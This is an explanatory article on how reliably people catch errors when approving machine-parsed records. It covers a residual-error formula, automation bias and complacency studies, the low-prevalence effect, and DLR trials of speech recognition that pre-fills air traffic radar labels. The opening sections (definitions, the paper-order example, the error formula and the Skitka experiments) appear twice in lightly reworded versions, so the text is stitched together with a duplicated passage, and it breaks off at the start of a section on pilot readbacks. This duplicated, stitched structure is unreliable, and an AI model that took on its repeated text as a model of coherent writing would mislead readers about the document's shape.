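# Do people catch errors when they check machine-parsed instructions?

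## What a sign-off step does and how its reliability is measured

Many computer systems convert speech, free text or documents into fields that other software can act on, such as a quantity, date, address or dose. Because the conversion sometimes goes wrong, designers often ask a person to check and approve the fields before the software acts on them. Air traffic controllers, clinicians, voters and bank clerks all do this kind of checking, in some cases on equipment that uses no AI. The step depends on people noticing when a field is wrong, and researchers can measure how often they do.

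### From the source to the action

Suppose an office manager in Britain emails a supplier, "Send 40 boxes of A4 paper to our Leeds office by 5/6, bill York, and don't deliver before nine." The email is the source, which can be any original speech, text, document or intention. A parser, which is any software that turns a source into fields, reads the email and fills in a form with the item, quantity, two addresses, date and earliest delivery hour. These fields and their values are the structured record, and the warehouse system will act only on that record. Before it does, a clerk at the supplier, called the operator, sees the form on a screen beside the email and accepts the form, edits a field or rejects the whole form. The sign-off step is the moment when the operator does one of these three things.

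The parser can get this short email wrong in at least five ways.

| Kind of error | The email | The record |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | 40 boxes | 400 boxes |
| Right value in the wrong field | deliver to Leeds, bill York | deliver to York, bill Leeds |
| Omission | not before nine | no earliest hour |
| Invented entry | nothing about speed | express delivery |
| Misapplied rule | 5/6, meaning 5 June | 6 May, because the parser put the month first |

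Some of these errors are easier to spot than others. An operator who goes down the form and looks up each value in the email has a fair chance of catching the 400 boxes and the express delivery, because the form shows both. An operator checking quickly can miss the swapped addresses, because both towns appear in the email. Nothing on the form points to the missing hour, so the operator will find it only by starting from the email and checking where each phrase went. Even a careful operator can miss the wrong date if they read 5/6 the way the parser did.

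A missed error is a wrong value that the operator accepts. The operator can also make a false correction, which changes a right value to a wrong one. For example, the operator might change a correct order of 40 boxes to 4 because 40 looks like too many for a small office. Any measure of a sign-off step's reliability has to count both kinds of mistake.

### The residual error rate

Reliability can be calculated from four quantities. The parser error rate, *e*, is the share of records that are wrong before anyone checks them. The catch rate, *d*, is the share of wrong records that the operator flags. The correction rate, *c*, is the share of flagged errors that the operator then corrects. The false-correction rate, *f*, is the share of correct records that the operator makes wrong.

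A record can then be wrong at the end for any of three reasons. The parser got it wrong and the operator missed it, which happens in a share *e*(1 − *d*) of all records. The parser got it wrong, the operator noticed, and the repair failed: *e·d*(1 − *c*). Or the parser got it right and the operator spoiled it: (1 − *e*)*f*. The sum is the residual error rate, the share of records that are wrong after the sign-off step:

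residual error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + *e·d*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Multiplying out the first two terms cancels *e·d* and leaves *e* − *e·d·c* + (1 − *e*)*f*. Without review the error rate is *e*, so review lowers it only if *e·d·c* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, which means the operator removes more errors than they add.

The two cases below each have 1,000 records, an operator who repairs every error they catch (*c* = 1), and a false-correction rate of 1%.

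| | *e* = 5%, *d* = 70% | *e* = 1%, *d* = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 50 | 10 |
| Missed by the operator | 15 | 6 |
| Right records spoiled | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Wrong after review | 24.5 | 15.9 |

Review halves the errors in the first case. In the second, it raises them by more than half, although the parser is five times better and the operator spoils correct records at the same rate. This happens because the operator has 990 correct records to spoil and only ten wrong ones to fix. When *f* is 1% and the parser errs on 5% of records, the operator must catch 19% of the errors to fix as many records as they spoil. When the parser errs on 1%, the operator must catch 99%. If the parser is any better than that, review adds more errors than it removes, even if the operator catches every parser error.

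These inputs are illustrations, and the formula simplifies real systems in important ways. It treats every error as equally bad, though wrongly recording 400 boxes is worse than wrongly recording a van at half past eight. It also assumes that a false correction produces a wrong record, but if the operator can only reject a record, and the source is then processed again, the result may be a delay instead. Finally, it requires errors to be counted in a fixed unit, such as fields or records. If a record has ten fields and the parser gets each one wrong 1% of the time, independently, about 9.6% of records contain at least one error. Two similar published error rates may therefore mean very different things if one counts fields and the other counts records.

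### Reliable compared with what?

A residual error rate means little without a baseline, and there are three natural ones. The strictest is a perfect record, in which no errors get through. The second is the error rate of the parser's unreviewed output, which the inequality above uses. The third is the error rate of manual entry, where people read the source and fill in the form themselves.

The same system can do well on one of the three comparisons and badly on another. In the first case above, 24.5 records per thousand are wrong after review, which falls short of perfection but is well below the parser's 50. Whether it is also better than manual entry depends on the clerks. If clerks typing straight from the emails would get 20 in a thousand wrong, the supplier's parser has made the work faster but less accurate, even with the review step.

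The approval rate, the share of records that operators accept unchanged, is the easiest number to collect, but it can't be used to make any of the three comparisons. With the parser that errs on 1% of records, an operator who catches every error and spoils nothing approves 99% of records, only one percentage point less than an operator who accepts everything without reading. Two operators can also have the same approval rate and opposite results. In a batch of 1,000 records with ten errors, one operator might reject exactly the ten wrong records, while another misses all ten and introduces errors into ten correct ones. Both approve 990 records, but the first leaves no errors and the second leaves 20.

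With a good parser, the approval rate should be high whether the operator is checking carefully or has stopped looking. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which records were wrong, either by checking a sample of approved records against the source or by planting known mistakes in the workflow (seeded errors, covered in "How to design and test a sign-off step").

### Following the machine, and ceasing to watch it

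Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of checking the evidence oneself. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, details what appears to be the same experiment.

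Eighty undergraduates each flew eight short trials. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever they passed a waypoint on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

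Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, while students without it missed 0.18. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on those six as 65%, but the mean implies about 59%.) The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although a correct gauge or map was in view each time. Only one of them followed none, and 23% followed all six. The students estimated that the aid was about 81% reliable at noticing events, when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith does not explain this very well.

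The same experiment also shows how much the choice of measure matters. Over all 100 events, the aided students gave more correct responses than the unaided students, 88.67 against 83.68, but they did badly on the events where the aid failed. The abstract of the 1999 article leads with the better performance of the unaided group, and Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) treated the gap as cause for alarm about cockpit design. That may well be the right emphasis for an airline, since a rare failure can kill people, but the overall score might matter more to the paper supplier.

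People may respond differently to missing advice than to incorrect advice. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues use the term "automation bias" for what incorrect advice triggers and "complacency" for what missing advice reveals. In the email example, the 400 boxes are incorrect advice and the dropped delivery hour is missing advice. An operator could be good at catching one kind of error and poor at catching the other, and a single catch rate for both would hide the difference.

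In a 1993 study of complacency, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers track a target and manage fuel by hand while an automated system monitored an engine. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, the volunteers with constant reliability were much worse at detecting the automation's failures. When engine monitoring was the only job, people detected failures very well with either kind of automation. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the later literature, also reports that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A catch rate measured with a clerk who only approves orders may therefore not hold for a clerk who approves them between phone calls.

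Most of the obvious remedies had no effect in Skitka's second experiment. Her group had 144 students work alone or in pairs with an aid that again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The group told some students only that they could verify the aid's instructions, told others that they must, and taught the rest about the two kinds of error and how to prevent them. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. Working with a partner, seeing the prompt and being required to verify made no difference. Students who were taught about the errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, against 3.84 with ordinary training. This teaching had no effect on how they handled the events that the aid failed to announce.

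This is discouraging, but I would not apply the numbers to an office. Nobody in either experiment compared a form with a document. The participants were students earning course credit who were doing several tasks at once under time pressure, and the partner also had multiplication problems to solve.

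## What a sign-off step does and how its reliability is measured

Many computer systems convert speech, free text or documents into fields that other software can act on, such as a quantity, a date, an address or a dose. Because the conversion sometimes goes wrong, designers often have a person review and approve the fields before the software acts on them. Air traffic controllers, clinicians, voters and bank clerks all do this kind of checking, in some cases on equipment that uses no AI. The safeguard depends on people noticing when a field is wrong, and researchers can measure how often people do.

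### From the source to the action

Suppose an office manager in Britain emails a supplier, "Send 40 boxes of A4 paper to our Leeds office by 5/6, bill York, and don't deliver before nine." The email is the source, which can be any original speech, text, document or intention. A parser (any software that turns a source into fields) reads the email and fills in a form with the item, quantity, two addresses, date and earliest hour. These fields and their values are the structured record, and the warehouse system will act only on that record. Before it does, a clerk at the supplier sees the form on a screen beside the email and accepts the form, edits a field or rejects the form. The clerk is the operator, and the moment of accepting, editing or rejecting is the sign-off step.

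The parser can get this short email wrong in at least five ways.

| Kind of error | The email | The record |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | 40 boxes | 400 boxes |
| Right value in the wrong field | deliver to Leeds, bill York | deliver to York, bill Leeds |
| Omission | not before nine | no earliest hour |
| Invented entry | nothing about speed | express delivery |
| Misapplied rule | 5/6, meaning 5 June | 6 May, because the parser put the month first |

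Some of these errors are easier to spot than others. An operator who goes down the form and looks up each value in the email has a fair chance of catching the 400 boxes and the express delivery, since both appear on the form. A quick check can miss the swapped addresses because both towns appear in the email. Nothing on the form points to the missing hour, so the operator will find it only by starting from the email and looking for each phrase on the form. Even a careful operator can miss the wrong date if they read 5/6 the same way the parser did.

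A wrong value that the operator accepts is a missed error. The operator can also make a false correction by changing a right value to a wrong one, such as changing a correct order of 40 boxes to 4 because 40 looks like too many for a small office. A fair measure of a sign-off step has to count both missed errors and false corrections.

### The residual error rate

Four quantities are enough to calculate the reliability of a sign-off step. The parser error rate, *e*, is the share of records that are wrong before the operator checks them. The catch rate, *d*, is the share of wrong records that the operator flags. The correction rate, *c*, is the chance that the operator correctly fixes a flagged error. The false-correction rate, *f*, is the share of correct records that the operator makes wrong.

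A record can then be wrong at the end for any of three reasons. The parser got it wrong and the operator missed it, which happens in a share *e*(1 − *d*) of all records. The parser got it wrong, the operator noticed, and the repair failed: *e·d*(1 − *c*). Or the parser got it right and the operator spoiled it: (1 − *e*)*f*. The sum is the residual error rate, the share of records that are wrong after the sign-off step:

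residual error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + *e·d*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Multiplying out the first two terms cancels *e·d* and leaves *e* − *e·d·c* + (1 − *e*)*f*. Without review, the rate is *e*. So review lowers the error rate only if *e·d·c* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, meaning that the operator removes more errors than they add.

The calculation below is for a weaker and a better parser, with 1,000 records each. The operator repairs every error they catch (*c* = 1), and the false-correction rate is 1%.

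| | Weaker parser: *e* = 5%, *d* = 70% | Better parser: *e* = 1%, *d* = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 50 | 10 |
| Errors the operator misses | 15 | 6 |
| Right records the operator spoils | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Wrong after review | 24.5 | 15.9 |

Review halves the number of errors with the weaker parser but raises it by more than half with the better one, where the operator can spoil any of 990 correct records and fix only ten wrong ones. At a false-correction rate of 1%, an operator must catch 19% of the weaker parser's errors to break even, and 99% of the better parser's. If the better parser improved even slightly, an operator with the same false-correction rate would do net harm even by catching every error.

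These inputs are illustrative, and the formula simplifies in ways that matter in practice. It treats every error as equally bad, though 400 boxes is a worse outcome than a van at half past eight. It also assumes that a false correction produces a wrong record, but if the operator can only reject a record, and the source is then processed again, the result may be only a delay. Finally, errors must be counted consistently, either per field or per record. If a record has ten fields and the parser gets each one wrong 1% of the time, independently, about 9.6% of records contain at least one error. Two similar published error rates may therefore describe very different performance if one counts fields and the other counts records.

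### Reliable compared with what?

A residual error rate means little without a baseline. The strictest baseline is zero errors after review. A more lenient one is the error rate of the parser's unreviewed output, which the inequality above uses. A third is the error rate of manual entry, where people read the source and fill in the form themselves.

The same system can pass by one standard and fail by another. With the weaker parser, 24.5 records in a thousand are still wrong after review, which is short of perfect but far fewer than the 50 the parser gets wrong on its own. Whether this is better than manual entry depends on the clerks. If clerks typing straight from the emails would get 20 in a thousand wrong, the parser has made the supplier's data entry faster but less accurate, and review has recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

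The approval rate, the share of records that operators accept unchanged, is the easiest number to collect, but it doesn't measure how well they check. When a parser errs on 1% of records, an operator who catches every error and spoils nothing approves 99% of them, only one percentage point less than an operator who accepts everything without reading. Two operators can also have the same approval rate and very different results. If ten of 1,000 records are wrong, a careful operator might reject exactly those ten, while a careless one misses them all and wrongly "fixes" ten good ones. Both approve 990 records, but the careful operator leaves no errors and the careless one leaves 20.

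With a good parser, the approval rate should be high whether the operator checks carefully or has stopped looking. To distinguish the two cases, someone has to know which records were wrong, either by checking a sample of approved records against the source or by planting known mistakes in the workflow (seeded errors, covered in "How to design and test a sign-off step").

### Following the machine, and ceasing to watch it

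Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of checking the evidence oneself. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment.

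Eighty undergraduates each flew eight short trials. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever they passed a waypoint on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail but the gauges and the map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

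Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, and students without it missed 0.18. Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on those six as 65%, but the mean works out nearer 59%. The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although a correct gauge or map was in view each time. Only one of them followed none, and 23% followed all six. The students estimated that the aid detected about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith does not explain their errors very well.

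Whether the aid helped again depends on the measure. Over all 100 events, the aided students did better than the unaided ones, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68, but they did badly on exactly the events where the aid failed. The abstract of the 1999 article leads with the better performance of the unaided group, and Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) treated the gap as cause for alarm about cockpit design. That may well be the right emphasis for an airline, since a rare failure can kill people. For the paper supplier, the overall score might matter more.

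People may respond differently to incorrect advice and missing advice. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues use "automation bias" for the problem that incorrect advice triggers and "complacency" for the one that missing advice reveals. In the email example, the 400 boxes are incorrect advice and the dropped delivery hour is missing advice. An operator could be good at catching one kind of error and poor at catching the other, and a single catch rate for both would hide the difference.

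In a 1993 experiment on complacency, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers track a target and manage fuel by hand while an automated system monitored an engine. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, the volunteers with constant reliability were much worse at detecting the automation's failures. When engine monitoring was the only job, people detected failures very well with either kind of automation. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a literature review, likewise reports that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A catch rate measured with clerks who only approve orders may therefore not hold for clerks who approve them between phone calls.

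The obvious remedies did poorly in a further experiment that Skitka reports. In it, 144 students worked alone or in pairs with an aid that again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Some students were told only that they could verify the aid's instructions, some were told that they must, and some were taught about the two kinds of error and how to prevent them. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. Having a partner, seeing the prompt and being told to verify made no difference. Students who were taught about the errors followed fewer wrong instructions, 2.59 out of six against 3.84 with ordinary training, but the teaching had no effect on how many unannounced events they missed.

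These results are discouraging, but the numbers probably do not carry over to an office. Nobody in either experiment compared a form with a document. The participants were students earning course credit and doing several tasks under time pressure, and the partner also had multiplication problems to solve.

### Starting from the number on the screen

Anchoring is the pull of a first number on a later estimate. In the classic demonstration, published in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people whose wheel stopped at 10, and 45 among people whose wheel stopped at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

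A parser's value is usually right, unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, so it is usually sensible for an operator to start from it. The risk that the displayed value will sway the operator should be greatest where reading the source takes judgement, as with a smudged figure or a total that the reader has to work out. An operator who looks at a source that plainly shows "40" has little to estimate. The wheel experiment gave people no document to look at. The experiment on company emission figures, in "Emission figures that an AI extracted from company reports", is closer to a real sign-off in that respect.

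### Errors that hardly ever occur

A better parser leaves fewer errors for the operator to find, and people miss rare things more often than common ones, a pattern psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers look for a tool in cluttered pictures, a rough stand-in for baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

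Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months, slowly enough that cancers stayed at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic. The comparison is imperfect because the first reading took place in a clinic and the second in a laboratory. But the radiologists thought the scans in the clinic were from real patients, which would probably make them more careful there.

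Haste may explain part of the effect. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, gave 20 young adults a similar search for tools. Ten of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Among the ten without the key, misses rose from 10% to 31% as the share of displays containing a tool fell from 50% to 2%. Among those with it, misses rose only from 4% to 10%, and the rise was not statistically significant. People had often seen the tool but answered "no" too fast to stop themselves. In later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, however, the effect persisted even when people could correct their answers.

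Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They separated sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a target from a non-target, from criterion, which is how much evidence the person wants before answering "present". When targets were rare, the criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations towards "absent", with no reliable effect on sensitivity. The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. A clerk approving orders seldom gets such feedback, so laboratory studies may exaggerate the problem. The direction of the effect looks solid, but its size is less certain. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias, and Caruso and colleagues could use fewer than half of roughly 140 eligible results.

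*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, reports no rise in misses for rare targets, even among novices, in a task much like one that Wolfe's group had used. This may be because the task was fairly easy. Fleck and Mitroff cite a 2003 radiology experiment by Gur and colleagues that found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy. Evans and colleagues point out that overall accuracy can stay level while misses go up and false alarms go down, and that a later reanalysis of Gur's data fits such a shift. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attributed the misses mainly to attention drifting off the task. If they are right, persuading operators to be more suspicious would help less than keeping their attention on the task.

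*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven countermeasures that Wolfe's group tried, including pairs of searchers and forced slower responses. Only one raised detection of rare targets: inserting bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, between the long stretches of rare ones. It also raised false alarms, as a change of criterion would. In the residual-error formula, this means *d* and *f* increase together.

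The worked example with the better parser probably makes review look worse than it would be, because it cut the catch rate to 40% but held false corrections at 1%. When errors become rare, false corrections usually become rarer too. In Fleck and Mitroff's group without the undo key, false alarms fell from 0.70% to 0.06%. With their low-prevalence figures, 20 wrong records in 1,000 and every caught error repaired, the formula shows review cutting the errors from 20 to about 7. Evans's radiologists had almost the same miss rate in the clinic, 30%, but they flagged 20% of the healthy cases. At those rates, with ten wrong records in 1,000, review would leave about 201 wrong. A clinic can tolerate this because a flagged mammogram leads to further evaluation, where doctors can correct the mistake, but an order desk that ships whatever the clerk last typed has no second check.

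## Spoken air traffic instructions turned into radar label entries

An air traffic controller guides aircraft by radio and also records each instruction on the radar screen. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and their partners have tested software that turns the controller's speech into that record, so the controller only has to check it. Unlike the clerk in the email example, controllers check the record against their own spoken instructions, which they cannot look at again, and they do so while directing the next aircraft. The complacency experiments suggest that this divided attention makes errors harder to notice.

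### From speech to a label field

Each aircraft on the screen has a small block of text beside it, called the radar label. In the Vienna trial described below, the first row showed the callsign. The second showed the aircraft's current level and speed and the level and speed the controller had cleared it for. The third showed its heading, next waypoint and route. A fourth row appeared only when the mouse rested on the label. Other systems, including software that warns of conflicts between aircraft, can also read these entries, so a wrong entry can affect those systems too.

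Ahrenhold, Helmke and colleagues (2023), in *Validating Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding for Pre-Filling Radar Labels*, give the example of a controller who says "air serbia seven echo lima descend four thousand feet, QNH one zero one one". (QNH is the pressure setting for the altimeter.) The software transcribes the speech, then extracts two commands, ASL7EL DESCEND 4000 ft and ASL7EL INFORMATION QNH 1011. Each command has a callsign, a type and a value. The software uses the callsign to find the aircraft's radar label and the type to find the field, so for the first command it enters 4,000 feet in the cleared altitude field of the Air Serbia label.

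A mistake in any of these parts can make the record wrong. A wrong value is the same kind of error as the 400 boxes of paper. A wrong callsign causes more trouble because it produces both an invented entry in another aircraft's label and an omission in the right one, which stays out of date. Controllers in the trial singled out wrong callsigns as a source of extra work.

Most failures began with misrecognised words. The software got about 3.1% of words wrong, with frequent errors involving "two" and "to". When the researchers gave it perfect transcripts, it extracted the callsign, type and value correctly for 99.3% of commands. Its recognition rate for full commands fell from 92.1% to 66.9% when it had no list of the aircraft then in the airspace.

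### The Vienna simulation

In autumn 2022, twelve controllers from Austro Control, the Austrian air navigation service, each spent a day at DLR's simulator in Braunschweig. They had 1 to 20 years of experience. After a training run, each guided arrivals to a single Vienna runway in four 35-minute runs, two with medium traffic (30 arrivals an hour) and two with heavy traffic (42 an hour). At each traffic level, they entered every instruction by mouse in one run, and the software filled in the labels in the other. People in another room played the pilots.

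The software showed its proposed values in purple, with a green button to accept them and a yellow one to reject them. Controllers could also correct a single value using a drop-down menu. If a controller did nothing for ten seconds, the system accepted the values.

The software recognised 92.5% of commands correctly and got 2.4% wrong. It rejected the remaining 5% or so, proposing nothing for them, so gaps were about twice as common as wrong commands. Gaps are probably also harder to spot, like the missing delivery hour in the email example, because the field presumably keeps showing the previous clearance.

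Ahrenhold and colleagues conclude that the software cut wrong or missing label entries from 11% to 4%. Their final count gives lower error rates of 7.0% with manual entry (445 errors for 6,317 commands) and 3.1% with the software (198 for 6,384). The 11% and 4% are closer to an earlier count, which works out to about 12% and 3%. In that count, the researchers expected a separate heading entry even when the controller had given the heading together with an instrument landing clearance. Dropping this requirement reduced the missing headings under manual entry from 351 to 108. By either count, the labels had fewer than half as many errors when the software filled them in.

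The controllers also had more attention to spare with the software. Ten minutes into each run, a second screen showed a Stroop test, in which a colour word appears in a different colour of ink and the person has to pick the ink colour. They could work on it when traffic allowed, for up to ten minutes. In medium traffic, they solved an average of 34.3 items with manual entry and 47.8 with the software. In heavy traffic, the averages were 19.9 and 34.2. Much of the difference probably comes from having less mouse work. Controllers set label values by hand 5,367 times in the manual runs and 126 times in the runs with the software. According to *Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding in Air Traffic Management* (Helmke and Ohneiser, 2024), a collection that reprints the study, clicking time fell by a factor of more than 30.

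### Where the correct answers came from

To count errors in the labels, the researchers needed to know what each field should have held at every moment. They ruled out having an observer listen and compare, because people who hear speech only once get roughly 4% to 11% of the words wrong. Instead, DLR staff transcribed every transmission and wrote out the commands it contained. The researchers then replayed these corrected commands through the software that fills the labels. This produced a complete history of the correct entries, which a program could compare with those recorded during the run. If someone found a mistake in the transcripts, the researchers could correct it and rerun the comparison.

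The method compares entries with what the controller said, so if a controller meant 4,000 feet but said 5,000, it counts 5,000 as the correct entry. It also depends on rules about which entries to expect, as the headings show. But it works equally well for both kinds of run, since the researchers recorded the controllers' speech in the manual runs too.

The table below combines the missing, wrong and extra entries in Ahrenhold and colleagues' final count. The rows do not add up exactly to the totals because the researchers adjusted the counts for practice effects and then rounded them.

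| Field | Errors with manual entry | Errors with pre-filled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 69 of 1,950 (3.5%) | 34 of 1,978 (1.7%) |
| Speed | 85 of 1,102 (7.7%) | 19 of 1,183 (1.6%) |
| Heading | 112 of 936 (12.0%) | 23 of 894 (2.6%) |
| Waypoint | 40 of 598 (6.7%) | 42 of 604 (7.0%) |
| Route | 101 of 301 (33.6%) | 23 of 289 (8.0%) |
| Rate of climb or descent | 15 of 63 (23.8%) | 6 of 64 (9.4%) |
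| Approach clearance or frequency change | 25 of 1,367 (1.8%) | 49 of 1,372 (3.6%) |
| All fields | 445 of 6,317 (7.0%) | 198 of 6,384 (3.1%) |

Almost all of the improvement came from a drop, from 380 to 130, in instructions that the controller had spoken but not entered, or had entered wrongly. Entries that matched nothing the controller had said barely changed, going from 65 to 68. In the waypoint field, these extra entries rose from 11 to 24, which cancelled out the fall in missing entries.

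The comparison with manual entry may also overstate the software's benefit. Vienna's controllers do not normally enter every instruction, and they were using an unfamiliar display. They do not enter routes in their own system, and Ahrenhold and colleagues explain the missing headings the same way. Without the heading and route fields, the error rate is about 4.6% with manual entry and 2.9% with the software, a much smaller improvement than when those fields are included.

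### What the controllers caught

The trial compared reviewed software output with manual entry, and the software did well in that comparison. The trial had no run in which the software's output went into the labels unchecked, so the results cannot show how much of the accuracy came from the software and how much from the controllers.

The software failed on about 7.5% of commands, and 3.1% of entries were wrong at the end. The controllers probably repaired a good many of the failures, but these percentages don't establish that they repaired more than half, because the first includes types of command that never appear in a label and the second includes extra entries.

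The speed data don't show how many errors controllers noticed and corrected. The software recognised 89% of speed commands, so it should have failed on roughly 130 of the 1,183 in the assisted runs. Controllers entered a speed by hand only 34 times, yet only 19 errors remained. Controllers sometimes repeated a command over the radio, for instance when a pilot did not answer, and this may have corrected some of the other errors, because the software could fill in the field on the second attempt without a click. Each of the 34 manual entries might have corrected a wrong value, filled a gap or replaced a correct value with a wrong one.

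Calculating how often controllers caught wrong values would require a list of the wrong values the software displayed and what the controller did about each one. The published totals do not separate wrong values from gaps, but they do show that controllers missed some of the software's failures, as Ahrenhold and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers add that controllers did not enter everything correctly by hand either.

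The questionnaires provide weak and mixed evidence about how well the controllers were checking. Controllers trusted the system more with the software, and the difference was larger in heavy traffic. Ahrenhold and colleagues suggest that heavy traffic left them less time to form doubts. This would be worrying if it meant that people checked least when they were busiest. With the software, controllers also reported that noticing when the data did not match the traffic took slightly more effort, by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. However, this was one of 15 questions on mental workload, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

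### When silence means yes

The ten-second rule is practical because most proposed values are right, and controllers in earlier trials complained about having to click a tick every time. A compulsory click would also take up some of the attention the software is supposed to free, and it would not prove that the controller had read the value.

But silence is even weaker evidence of a check than a click, because the controller may not have looked at the label. Even a careful controller may need more than ten seconds to get back to a label when busy. The rule also does more harm when a value is wrong than when it is missing, because the system accepts a wrong value that the controller hasn't read.

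Controllers may have missed errors in the field for approach clearances and frequency changes because it was in the fourth row of the label, which stayed hidden until they moved the mouse over it. A controller making the entry by hand had to open the row, but a value entered by the software could pass the time limit without ever being visible. Missing or wrong entries in this field rose from 13 to 34, and the overall increase in errors was statistically significant. Ahrenhold and colleagues attribute the difference to the design of the experiment. Errors fell in the field for rate of climb or descent, which was in the same row, and this suggests that the hidden row doesn't fully explain the increase. But that field had only about 60 commands in each condition, too few to settle the question.

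Pilots follow the voice on the radio, so a wrong label does not directly steer an aircraft. Automatic acceptance is therefore less dangerous here than for the paper supplier, whose warehouse acts on the form. Ahrenhold and colleagues also argue that existing alarms would prevent any critical event, which seems too confident. Some alarms compare an aircraft's path with its clearance, and if they take the clearance from the label, a wrong entry could cause a false alarm or suppress a real one.

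Kleinert, Ohneiser and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Aspects of Supporting Apron Controllers with Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding*, tested similar software with 14 controllers who direct aircraft on the ground at Frankfurt Airport. It recognised 91.8% of commands in a simulation. One controller said that having to check the software after each instruction left less freedom over timing. Another said that errors were always visible, but a controller could not report errors they had missed. The researchers listed overconfidence among the risks and proposed to assess it by asking what would happen if nobody corrected the software's mistakes.

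These were all simulations. Ahrenhold and colleagues wrote in 2023 that air traffic control did not yet use such software in daily operations. A companion paper on the Vienna work, *Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding for Radar Label Maintenance Support Increases Safety* (Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues, 2023), concluded that the software was reliable enough for operations rooms. *Supporting Simulation Pilots by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding* (Helmke, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) still called speech applications in air traffic management "prototypic".

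### Confirming a value by looking at it

An eye tracker can at least show which labels the controller looked at. *Integrating Eye- and Mouse-Tracking with Assistant Based Speech Recognition* (Ohneiser, Adamala and Salomea, 2021) describes a display that uses eye tracking this way. The team tried it in May 2021 in a simulation of arrivals at Düsseldorf. When the software proposed a value, the system waited until an infrared tracker below the screen detected the controller's eyes resting on that label. It then drew a green frame around the label and allowed ten seconds for corrections before accepting the value. As a backup, the controller could rest the mouse on the label instead.

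If the controller did not look, a frame appeared around the label and changed colour every five seconds, from white to yellow to light blue to dark blue. After 25 seconds without a look, the system rejected the value. This reverses the Vienna rule for a controller who is busy elsewhere. Leaving unseen values out of the record prevents some wrong entries but also omits some correct ones. Since most proposals are correct, many correct entries could be lost if controllers often took longer than 25 seconds to look.

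Looking at a label does not mean the controller has checked it. The tracker only had to identify the label, not whether the controller was reading the speed or the altitude. In the trial, 42% of controllers' eye fixations were on labels, and controllers have many reasons to look at one. Someone reading a callsign could start the ten-second countdown for an altitude they never noticed. Ohneiser and colleagues point out that a person can stare at a spot without taking anything in. On a label like Vienna's, a glance could also confirm an entry in the hidden row.

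Ohneiser and colleagues found that confirmation by gaze was feasible, but they tested it with only two people, a licensed controller and a former trainee. The display lagged by about a second, and some commands did not reach the traffic simulator properly. More importantly, the trial provides little evidence about whether the participants would catch wrong values, because the software filtered out nearly all misrecognised commands as implausible before they reached the screen.

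### Comparing what the controller said with what the pilot repeated

Radio communication already has a check that predates this software. The pilot repeats each safety-related instruction as they heard it, and the controller compares this "readback" with what they said to catch mistakes.

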